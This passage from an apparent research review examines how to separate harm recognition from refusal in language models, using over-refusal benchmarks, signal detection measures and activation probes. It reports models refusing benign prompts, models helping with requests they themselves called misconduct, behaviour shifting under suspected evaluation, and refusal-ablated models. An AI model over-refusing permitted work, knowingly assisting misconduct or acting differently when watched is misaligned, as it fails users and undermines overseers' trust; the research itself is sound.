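| Ethics: the request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |
| None given | 23% |
| Policy: the model's rules forbid it | 6% |
| Capacity: the model says it is unable | 1% |

The third layer covers wording. About 90% of the refusals were explicit, and the rest were implied. In 39% of the refusals, the model also provided a safer alternative.

A refusal that gives ethical reasons contains a judgement about harm. Claude Opus 4.6 gave such reasons in 92% of its refusals, while 92% of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason at all. If a researcher uses the same replies to score both recognition and refusal, Claude will appear to recognise far more harm, even if both models would give the same answers when asked directly whether the requests are harmful.

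Some refusals are capacity-based, such as a reply that the model can't open a file, and have nothing to do with harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that this distinction also appears in activations, where directions for safety and content-policy refusals resembled one another more than they resembled directions for missing abilities or unclear requests. Mixing these kinds of refusal would lower the correlation between recognition and refusal even if the model consistently acted on its judgement of harm.

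### The four-way table

Once each request has a label and each reply has a score, the results fit into a four-cell table. In this invented example, a well-behaved model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 5 | 95 |

Suppose a measure intended to detect harm records only whether the model refuses. On all 200 requests, its AUROC is 0.95, which most researchers would take as evidence that it detects harm. On the ten requests in the off-diagonal cells (the harmful ones the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused), its AUROC is 0, because it scores every harmless request above every harmful one. A perfect measure of harm would have an AUROC of 1 on either set. The other 190 requests can't be used to tell the two measures apart, because the model refused all the harmful ones and accepted all the harmless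 ones.

A well-behaved model refuses few harmless requests and accepts few harmful ones. The harmless requests it refuses often contain alarming words, and the harmful ones it accepts often sound technical or routine, so a measure that only reacts to alarming words would fail on these requests too. Accepting a harmful request also doesn't show whether the model recognised the harm, so the researcher has to ask the model whether those same requests are harmful.

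### Over-refusal benchmarks

Over-refusal benchmarks supply harmless requests that models may refuse. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) has 250 safe prompts in ten categories and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The safe prompts superficially resemble dangerous ones. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) quotes the example "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" OR-Bench later extended this approach to 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, how safe a model was had a correlation of 0.89 with how often it refused harmless requests.

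*RefusalBench*, from May 2026, uses biology. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, and within a set the task stays the same while the target changes from a benign human protein to a borderline one and then to a "dual-use" one, such as a toxin. The 19 models refused 20.0% of the benign prompts, 33.6% of the borderline ones and 41.8% of the dual-use ones. These averages conceal very different models:

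| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 points |

Kimi and Llama behave in opposite ways, but neither model's refusals vary much with the target's risk. These models may still be able to tell a toxin from a human enzyme, since a model that refuses everything or nothing would respond the same way whether or not it recognized the difference. The dual-use prompts also keep a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them isn't always right. And some refusals may not come from the model itself. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts, every refusal by an Anthropic model came from a content filter around it. Researchers can avoid this filter problem by running open-weight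 models themselves.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate how well refusals track harm from how willing a model is to refuse. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means more willingness to refuse. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0. One that refuses 50% and 2.3% also has a $d'$ of 2, but its $c$ is 1. It refuses much less, yet its refusals track harm equally well.

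Gupta and Tanwisuth applied these formulas to 13 models while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. As the instructions became more specific, $c$ fell from 0.51 to 0.36, but $d'$ hardly moved (2.36 and 2.41). The more specific instructions made the models more willing to refuse without making their refusals more accurate. Models can also differ from one another mainly in their willingness to refuse. In *TenetBench* (2026), which tests models in Russian against professional codes of ethics, the models largely shared an order in which they would decline requests and differed mainly in how many they declined. Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that $d'$ describes refusals and does not directly measure recognition.

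### The same request as a question and as a task

Meguimtsop and Acuna did measure both. Besides asking the eight models whether each request was misconduct, they sent the models the same requests as ordinary tasks in separate conversations. On the most covert requests, the models saw misconduct in 91% of cases and refused 33%. Of the requests that a model had itself called misconduct, it went on to help with 66%. Filling in the other cells by subtraction gives this table:

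| Most covert requests | Refused | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Called misconduct | 31% | 60% |
| Not called misconduct | 2% | 7% |

The reverse mismatch, refusing a request without recognising anything wrong with it, is rare, at about 2%. The rate can't be higher on the legitimate requests, because the models refused only 2% of those in total. Models also varied widely in how often they helped despite recognising a problem. Across all misconduct requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of those it had recognised and GPT-4o with 72.5%.

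Much of the gap between 91% and 33% comes from a difference in thresholds, so it is not strong evidence that recognition and refusal are different traits. The models called about 25% of legitimate requests misconduct but refused only 2% of them. Putting the rates for the most covert requests into the formulas above gives a $d'$ of about 2.0 for the models' stated judgements and 1.6 for their refusals. Over all misconduct requests, where the models refused 58%, $d'$ is about 2.1 for judgements and 2.3 for refusals. The stated judgements therefore separate misconduct from legitimate requests somewhat better than refusals do when the misconduct is covert, but no better overall. These rough calculations use rounded averages over eight models. They suggest that the models need much less evidence to call a request misconduct than to refuse it, and that a stricter question would have produced a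 smaller gap.

Bugaud compared explaining a harm with helping to commit it in five open-weight models of 12 to 70 billion parameters. The models explained the harm well and then gave substantive help in 4% of cases for human trafficking, 53% for scientific fraud and 79% for surveillance. In every domain, this share was 7 to 17 percentage points below the overall rate of helping. The models could apparently explain the harm almost everywhere, and the domains differed in whether the models would help. The design included no harmless scenarios, so it can't show how often the models would have explained a harm that wasn't there.

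*Blind Refusal* comes closest to the opposite mismatch. Pattison and colleagues wrote requests for help in evading rules that don't deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of these requests. Their replies engaged with what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, which means many refusals came from models that had recognised a reason to help. However, recognition was measured from the same reply as the refusal, so the measure misses anything a model recognised but left out of a one-sentence refusal.

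Gondil's predictions are a check on the "asked refusal" score in the previous section's invented matrix. The four models predicted their own refusals correctly 80.0% to 95.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times but wrongly predicted an answer only 3 times. The harm rating that a model gave a request was the strongest predictor of error, though the correlation was only 0.27. This may be because models answer "would you refuse this?" partly by judging how harmful the request is, in which case the asked refusal score partly measures recognition.

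### Overlap between the two methods

Asking a model about an action and asking it to perform the action are not fully independent tests, because the answer "No" and a refusal use many of the same words. Meguimtsop and Acuna rewrote 32 misconduct requests from instructions into questions about whether the action was acceptable, and the refusal rate rose from 52% to 88%. But a model that replies "No, that would mislead readers" has answered the question. The judge model probably counted some of these answers as refusals, which would explain part of the increase. Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion experiment, described later, avoids this problem by making "No" the answer for harmless requests.

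Safety training may also shape both scores. A model trained on thousands of refusals that give ethical reasons has learned to talk about harm as well as to decline, so its stated judgement is partly a learned way of responding. Other training can change that judgement too. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compared several ways of making models comply with harmful requests and found that some left their stated harm judgements intact while others destroyed them. A model that stops calling requests harmful may have lost the ability to recognise harm, or it may still recognise harm without mentioning it.

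Measuring can also change the result. Recent models often suspect that a request is a test, and *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links whether they comply to the kind of test they suspect, so they may refuse differently in tests than in real use. Asking models to assess harm has a larger and better-documented effect. Chu and colleagues gave models hateful texts to translate. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced harmful output every time under ordinary instructions, but only 27.7% of the time when told to check the text for safety first. After checking, every model they tested acted in line with its own verdict in more than 93.5% of cases. When Meguimtsop and Acuna told models to assess each request before responding, the refusal rate for the most covert requests rose from 33% to 76%.

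Asking a model about harm in the same conversation as the harmful request changes the refusal rate that the question was meant to explain. Asking in a separate conversation avoids this, but it shows only that the model can recognise the harm when asked. Finding out whether the model registered the harm while it was helping requires examining its activations.

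## How prompts, tokens and layers decide which direction is found

Measuring harm recognition from activations avoids the ambiguity of replies, but a researcher has to choose which prompts to contrast, which layer and tokens to read, whether to wrap each prompt in a chat template, and which formula to use to turn two groups of activations into a direction. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, these choices are the method. If two reasonable sets of choices produce different rankings of the same requests, part of each ranking is method variance.

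Llorente-Saguer varied several of these choices in 12 small open-weight models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3), each with a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a refusal-ablated copy of the instruction-tuned model.

### The same separation in 12 models

For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, and used another 50 of each to choose the layer. The test set had 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. It included harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench and safe prompts from XSTest, none of which were used in the fitting. Base models have no chat template, so the main comparison used the bare text of each prompt.

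The plain difference in means reached an average AUROC of 0.975. A second version, which adjusts that direction in small steps to rank more harmful–harmless pairs correctly, averaged 0.982, with individual models between 0.970 and 0.991. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model, never got above 0.67. Larger Qwen3.5 models, up to 9 billion parameters, gave similar results to the small ones.

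Removing refusal made little difference. Llorente-Saguer reports a gap of at most 0.003 between refusal-ablated and instruction-tuned models. That figure fits one comparison in the results, in which the instruction-tuned model's direction, applied unchanged to the refusal-ablated model, came within 0.003 of that model's own direction. When each model has its own direction and layer, the gap is up to 0.007 with the adjusted direction and 0.014 with the plain difference in means.

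Directions from base models also worked on the matching instruction-tuned models in three of the four families:

| Family | Angle between base and instruction-tuned directions | AUROC of base direction on instruction-tuned model | AUROC of that model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 3 | 73° | 0.922 | 0.979 |

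In Gemma 3, training after pretraining rotated the direction by 73°, and the base model's direction lost much of its accuracy. The separation remained, since a new direction fitted to the instruction-tuned model reached 0.979. Llorente-Saguer does not settle why this family differs.

The separation is therefore present before safety training and remains after refusal is removed. Of the four readings in the opening section, harm recognition and an artefact of the prompts both predict this pattern. The refusal reading fits it less well, but the test has two weaknesses. Llorente-Saguer reports no refusal rates for the refusal-ablated models, which other people made and published. The bare prompts also lack the template that tells a chat model to start answering, so a signal of upcoming refusal may have been weak in these activations even before ablation.

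### What AUROC hides

AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones nobody would use. Suppose 980 of 1,000 harmless prompts score below every harmful prompt, and the other 20 score above every harmful prompt. The AUROC is 0.98. If a filter may flag at most 1% of harmless prompts, its threshold must fall among the scores of those 20, so it catches no harmful prompts. If the scores in both groups instead follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with the same AUROC and the same 1% limit catches about 72% of harmful prompts.

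The share of harmful prompts caught at that threshold is the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions in two ways. The plain difference in means caught 70.6% of harmful prompts and the adjusted direction caught 79.7%, although their AUROCs differ by only 0.007 and the directions are on average 9° apart. The direction from the Gemma 3 base model caught 17.5% when applied to the instruction-tuned model, whose own direction caught 75.1%.

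These percentages are less stable than AUROC because only seven or eight of the 750 harmless prompts determine the threshold. For the refusal-ablated Qwen2.5 model, the rate is 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 84%.

The harmless prompts that rank highest matter for validity as well as for filtering, because they are often the ones that only look harmful. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same test set but caught only 30% of harmful prompts. It caught 80% to 95%, depending on the harmful collection, when the harmless prompts were all ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and 15% to 31% when they were all alarming but harmless prompts from XSTest.

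Llorente-Saguer's directions showed the opposite pattern and did better on XSTest (average rates of 77% to 94%) than on Alpaca (60% to 87%). This could mean that they respond to harm and not to alarming words. But XSTest prompts are mostly questions, while the harmful collections are largely commands, so a direction that partly separates commands from questions would also do well on XSTest.

### Which tokens and which layer

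To get one list of numbers per prompt, a researcher can read a single token or combine several. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes three common options. Last-token reading uses only the final token. Mean pooling averages over all tokens, which dilutes a signal present in only a few. Max pooling takes each coordinate's largest value across the tokens, which preserves such a signal but is more sensitive to outliers. In the paper's tests on company-related texts, the last token worked best for measuring environmental content, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content.

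Llorente-Saguer used max pooling for the main comparison, and also compared it with last-token reading on the four instruction-tuned models, using prompts in the chat template for both. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction using last-token reading with a template. At the same layer, the two methods gave directions about 73° apart on average. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly on its own activations, with AUROCs of 0.990 for max pooling and 0.991 for the last token. Each also worked on the other's activations, with AUROCs of 0.983 for the max-pooled direction and 0.940 for the last-token direction.

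Max pooling combines numbers from different tokens into one list, so the result usually doesn't match the model's state at any token. A detector can still use the pooled list, but the mismatch matters for claims about what the model uses, because no later layer receives that list.

In readings from the last token, wrapping the prompt in its template raised the true-positive rate from 69% to 91% at a 1% false-positive rate. This improvement could come from better information about harm or from the model's upcoming refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that tokens differ in which of the two they reflect more strongly.

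The first token of a prompt cannot carry information about the request that follows, because a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. *Skin-Deep* (2026) measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in five chat models. Effect sizes were at most 0.27 at the first token, compared with 1.98 to 4.63 with mean pooling.

Even text added after the request changes what a probe finds. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) appended a short sentence to each user message and applied probes at the end of that sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, asking the model to label the input "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUROC by 3.8 percentage points. Asking it to label the input "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, raised the average by 3.6 points, while adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean barely changed it. Asking the model to read the message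 carefully also barely changed the average, but it lowered the AUROC on one dataset from 83% to 63%. The user messages and the model stayed the same, so these differences are method variance.

The choice of layer mattered little in three of Llorente-Saguer's model families, where the difference in means gave an AUROC above 0.92 from early layers onward. In Qwen2.5, its AUROC fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20 and recovered only near the end of the network. A score based on the angle between an activation and a fitted direction had an AUROC above 0.95 in those layers. The low values therefore came from the difference-in-means formula, but a researcher who used only that formula could have concluded that Qwen2.5 represents harm poorly through most of its depth.

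### Why a large angle need not mean a different measure

The Campbell-Fiske criteria compare scores, whereas an angle compares two directions, and the relation between the two comparisons depends on how the activations vary. An angle of 73° between the max-pooling and last-token directions is therefore not enough to show that the two methods measure different things.

Let $x$ be an activation vector and $u$ and $v$ two directions, so that a prompt's scores are $u^\top x$ and $v^\top x$. Let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each pair of activation values varies together across prompts. The scores then have variances $u^\top S u$ and $v^\top S v$ and covariance $u^\top S v$. Their correlation is

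$$r = \frac{u^\top S v}{\sqrt{(u^\top S u)(v^\top S v)}}$$

The cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$ is the same expression without $S$. It equals the correlation if all activation values vary independently and by the same amount. In that case, scores from directions 73° apart would correlate at only 0.29.

Now take two features that each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

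The two directions are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. But their scores have a covariance, $u^\top S v$, of 0.9 and variances of 1, so the scores correlate at 0.9 and rank prompts in nearly the same order.

Two directions separated by a small angle can also give weakly correlated scores. If two features are independent and have variances of 1 and 100, scores along the first feature and along a direction tilted 20° from it towards the second correlate at only 0.26, because the second feature accounts for most of the variance in the tilted direction's scores.

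Real activations are closer to these examples than to the case of equal, independent values. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that removing one to five dominant dimensions completely changed which pairs of tokens looked similar by cosine. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on one kind of true and false statement were tested on another. The formula above accounted for 98% of the variation in their AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Some probes with a cosine near zero still transferred with an AUROC of 0.99. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mostly along fewer than 100, so the cosine largely compared parts of the probes that had no effect on their scores.

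That work concerns truth, but the evidence on harm is consistent with it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harm probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied them to each model's instruction-tuned version and to a version fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The directions turned by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Under the DeepSeek fine-tuning, the rotation was not specific to harm, since directions for properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by comparable amounts.

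Llorente-Saguer's random directions show how little an angle can reveal. They lay about 88° from the harm direction, almost perpendicular to it, and still separated the prompts with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74. (Llorente-Saguer reversed any random direction that scored below 0.5.)

Correlations between scores have a problem of their own, because any two measures that separate the same two groups will correlate across them. Suppose two scores each have an AUROC of 0.98, follow bell curves within each group, and are unrelated among the harmful prompts and among the harmless ones. The averages of the two groups then lie about $d = 2.9$ standard deviations apart on both scores. In a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the correlation is

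$$r = \frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4} = \frac{2.1}{3.1} \approx 0.68$$

So two measures would appear to agree well even if they shared only the contrast used to build them. Computing the correlation separately for harmful and harmless prompts avoids this.

The numerator of the correlation between the two directions' scores requires the covariance between max-pooled and last-token activations, because each direction is applied to different activations. Llorente-Saguer reports angles and AUROCs but not this correlation, and leaves open whether the directions reflect one feature or two. The 73° angle between them doesn't settle the question, because the same angle accompanied a serious loss of accuracy in Gemma 3 but only a slight loss when the max-pooled direction was applied to last-token activations.

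### Removing a direction and fitting a new one

Llorente-Saguer used a second test to find out whether the directions are interchangeable. The test ablates a direction $w$ of length 1,

$$x' = x - (x^\top w)\,w,$$

and then fits a new direction to what is left. A high AUROC for the new direction means that the remaining activations still separate harmful from harmless prompts. The averages below are for the four instruction-tuned models.

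| Direction removed | Activations tested | AUROC before | AUROC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooled, bare prompt | Max-pooled, bare prompt | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Last token, chat template | Last token, chat template | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Last token, chat template | Max-pooled, chat template | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Last token, chat template | Max-pooled, bare prompt | 0.98 | 0.98 |

(The paper gives a second set of results for the test in the second row. It matches for the two Qwen models but not for Llama 3.2, where the AUROC after refitting is 0.81 instead of 0.60.)

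Llorente-Saguer concludes from the first two rows that each extraction procedure concentrates the harm signal along one direction. The test is weak evidence for this conclusion, because removing the difference in means gives harmful and harmless prompts the same average in the fitting data. No linear score can then be higher on average for the harmful prompts, so a large drop in AUROC is almost guaranteed. For example, if ten features all rose by the same amount for harmful prompts, the difference in means would point along all ten, and removing it would remove the average difference in each. The AUROC would collapse even though the signal was spread across ten features.

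The last two rows show that max-pooled activations separate the prompts without the last-token direction, but not that the two directions measure different properties. In the example with a covariance of 0.9, removing the first feature would leave the second, which carries nearly the same information. Llorente-Saguer also notes that the max-pooled difference in means kept 89% to 99% of its length after the removal, but those percentages depend only on its angle to the removed direction. At 73°, a vector keeps 96% of its length (the sine of 73°), whatever the activations represent.

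These rows also make the result for refusal-ablated models less surprising. The edit to their weights removes a last-token direction that the max-pooled measure barely depends on, so a successful edit could stop refusals without changing that measure much.

### Shortcuts in the prompts

The directions could still be measuring an artefact of the prompts. Final punctuation alone would have separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99, about as well as the harm directions did after Llorente-Saguer removed it. Removing it deals with one shortcut, but the collections also differ in topic, vocabulary and phrasing. Such differences can produce a high AUROC even in an untrained network, as the section on training describes.

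In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what probes for malicious requests detect. They trained classifiers on the last token's activations at the last layer, mostly using one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts at a time. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new prompts from the same collections. Classifiers that counted words and short word sequences, without access to a language model, did nearly as well, mostly above 95%.

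Wang and colleagues then tested seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on other collections. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions.

| Test collection | Content | Accuracy across models and training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Same collections as in training | both | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly | harmless | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench | harmful | 0.0–30.5% |
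| AdvBench | harmful | 0.4–43.4% |

Llorente-Saguer's directions transferred from AdvBench to HarmBench with an AUROC of 0.961 against Alpaca. The sharp difference from the numbers above comes partly from the metric. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share that scores above a fixed threshold. If every score shifts downward on a new dataset, accuracy can fall to zero while harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones. Tsatsos found a milder version of this. A threshold that flagged 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts flagged only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, but the same probes still ranked those toxic prompts above alarming but harmless ones with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84.

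Random guessing would flag about half of the harmful prompts, so accuracies near zero also suggest a systematic error. A likely cause is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions. The prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench are also mostly instructions, so a probe that had learned this difference would classify most of them as harmless.

In a more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammatical structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompt collections misclassified 63% to 92% of these rewrites as malicious. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench so that they no longer followed the original pattern, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes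 also misclassified 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as malicious.

The result held for other kinds of classifier, for early, middle and late layers, and for both base and instruction-tuned models. Probes on the first layer, where the model has combined little information across tokens, reached 94% to 98% on the training collections. This kind of separation therefore requires neither safety training nor much processing by the model.

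Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned phrasing and trigger words instead of harm. This is convincing for these probes, but it doesn't follow that the activations lack information about harm. The probes didn't have to distinguish a bomb from bread in training, because every training prompt of that form was harmful. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts. GPT-4o's rephrasing may also have worked partly by making the prompts sound like the ordinary instructions in Alpaca, which would be another effect of style.

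### Controls and what they leave open

The simplest control is a classifier that uses only the words in a prompt. Tsatsos trained one on XSTest, whose unsafe prompts use the same alarming words as its safe ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for probes on the four base models. On OR-Bench, the classifier reached 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. These base models therefore contain some information about harm that simple word statistics miss, but the probes partly respond to how harmful a request sounds. The control also can't rule out that the probes use subtler features unrelated to harm, such as tone or genre.

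Testing a probe on a collection it wasn't trained on guards against quirks of a single source. David and Fomin trained probes on all but one of 13 safety benchmarks and tested on the remaining one. They cite earlier work in which this lowered AUROC by 8 to 16 percentage points compared with testing on familiar collections. But a probe can still rely on a shortcut that several collections share. Many harmful collections contain short, blunt commands, and the researchers who built them often borrowed from one another's style. David and Fomin also compared every harmful collection with the same pool of harmless prompts, so a probe could still score better by detecting whatever sets that pool apart. They don't claim that their probes detect harm itself.

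Control tasks address a different worry, that the probe does the work and not the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels. The gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the random one is its selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

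A probe powerful enough to learn arbitrary labels has low selectivity. Hewitt and Liang developed this measure for grammar tasks. They gave each word one random label wherever it appears, so a probe can learn the labels and apply them to new sentences. Selectivity is hard to interpret even there because, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out, activations may encode the information needed for the random task, such as which word they belong to. That paper's probe scored 74% on random labels, although other tests suggested that the probe itself contributed little.

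Testing a probe on random labels does almost nothing to rule out shortcuts. A probe that detects full stops would separate AdvBench from Alpaca perfectly and fail on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. If each prompt had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new prompts, so nearly any harm probe would look selective.

A control has to target a suspected shortcut, so it can't rule out shortcuts that nobody has thought of. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls for probes that might rely on a token's position. One gives all tokens at the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among tokens at the same position, which tests whether the probe separates cases that position can't distinguish. For a harmfulness probe, a researcher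 could shuffle the labels among prompts of the same grammatical form, or compute AUROC separately for questions and commands.

Cleaned prompts such as "How to make a bread" can also serve as harmless training examples. A probe then can't rely on the shortcut that Wang and colleagues exposed, because the harmful and harmless prompts have the same structure. But it could still separate them by how odd the cleaned prompts are. GPT-4o was told to choose replacement words that sound or look like the originals, and the example in its instructions changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes".

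Matched pairs written for the purpose are more natural. For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) took harmful requests from 31 public collections and had Claude rewrite each as a real person might type it, along with a harmless twin that shares most of its words. One request asks which printer can produce passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and its twin asks about "stage money" notes. When a word kept appearing on one side, Wu and Wei used it on the other side in later pairs. They built the pairs because probes on many public collections were already near their ceiling with 32 labelled examples, which left little room to measure improvement from more data. Llorente-Saguer's difference in means similarly stopped improving at about 50 examples per group, which may also be because the contrast was easy.

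If paired statements differ by a word such as "not", a probe can detect the word rather than its meaning. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested for this in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* by replacing the negation in matched harmful and safe statements with a meaningless marker. If consistency scores depended on meaning, this change should lower them. The scores fell in some of the 16 models but not in others.

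Even good pairs depend on their writer's idea of harm, and the two requests in each pair differ in the few words that make one of them harmful. The pairs also don't control for refusal at all, because a well-behaved chat model refuses to help with the twenty-pound notes but helps with the stage money.

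## Separating harmfulness from refusal in a model's activations

Zhao and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. For each model, they collected harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused. They then checked whether each request's activations resembled those of requests that matched it in harmfulness or those of requests that got the same response.

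### What the activations group together at each token

The requests were plain instructions without any jailbreak wording. Refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, the two ordinary groups, served as reference clusters. For each exception, Zhao and colleagues measured how much closer its activation lay to one cluster than to the other. When they compared many token positions, they used a difference of cosines:

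$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

Here $h$ is the activation for the request and each $\mu$ is the centre of a cluster. A positive score places the request with the refused harmful ones.

| Exception | At the instruction token | At the post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | closer to refused harmful requests | closer to accepted harmless requests |
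| Harmless but refused | closer to accepted harmless requests | closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations grouped requests by harmfulness at the instruction token and by the model's response at the post-instruction token. Both columns used the same requests and model, so the two tokens carry different information. The bottom row also suggests that the grouping at the instruction token doesn't just reflect alarming words, because then many over-refused requests would have fallen in the harmful cluster. A difference in style between harmful and harmless prompts is harder to rule out, because a harmful request keeps its style whether or not the model answers it.

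Zhao and colleagues also read nearby tokens, including all those that the chat template adds after the request, and averaged the scores over the middle layers. Only the instruction token grouped both kinds of exception by harmfulness in all the models. Earlier tokens can't carry the whole request, so their failure isn't surprising. But someone who read the activations one token later could have reached a different conclusion about what the model recognises.

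Zhao and colleagues point out that the results in the right-hand column could also occur if the model accepts harmful requests because it misjudges them as harmless. Its activations would then lie near the harmless cluster even if they represented only how harmful the model judges a request to be. The clusters alone can't rule this out, so the case that harmfulness and refusal are represented separately depends on steering.

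### Two directions with a cosine of 0.1

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters of activations at the instruction token. The refusal direction comes from the post-instruction token, where *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* also looked for it. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, which corresponds to an angle of about 84°.

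This number is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because angles are a poor guide to how scores correlate, as the previous section explained. The comparison also changes both the trait and the method, since it reads harmfulness at one token and refusal at another. Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions were about 73° apart even though both contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones, so a different way of reading the tokens can produce most of such an angle by itself. A small cosine also doesn't guarantee separate effects. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that two perpendicular directions can still interact when a researcher intervenes on one of them.

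The choice of prompts also affects how separate harm and refusal appear. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that over-refused prompts in a test set can produce a low cosine between the harm and refusal directions, even in a model whose refusals mostly follow harm. A similar effect may explain a result in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. The paper computed the usual refusal direction from refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones. This direction was stable, with an average cosine of 0.96 between directions from small random samples and the one from the full set. But a direction from refused and accepted *harmless* prompts had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual one. If both contrasts measured only refusal, one might expect them to give the same direction. Either the usual direction contains a good deal of information about harm, or over-refusal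 has other causes, such as alarming words.

Later work has found similar angles between harm and refusal directions in other models and settings. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, between the refusal direction and a harm direction taken from closely matched harmful and harmless requests. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studied long conversations in which a user works towards a harmful request. Directions from the instruction token usually separated the conversations better than directions from the post-instruction token, and the cosine between the two was again low. However, the post-instruction direction in this study came from contrasting successful attacks with failed ones, so it isn't quite the refusal direction of the earlier work.

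### The reply-inversion task

Steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction makes all three models Zhao and colleagues tested refuse harmless requests. This result can't show whether a direction represents harm recognition or only promotes refusal.

To tell these apart, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it call for opposite words. They placed each request inside a question that asks whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In an ordinary chat, a model that considers a request harmful starts with words of refusal. In this task it should start with "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

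| Request in the question | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | none | No |
| Make a cake | add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | none | Certainly |
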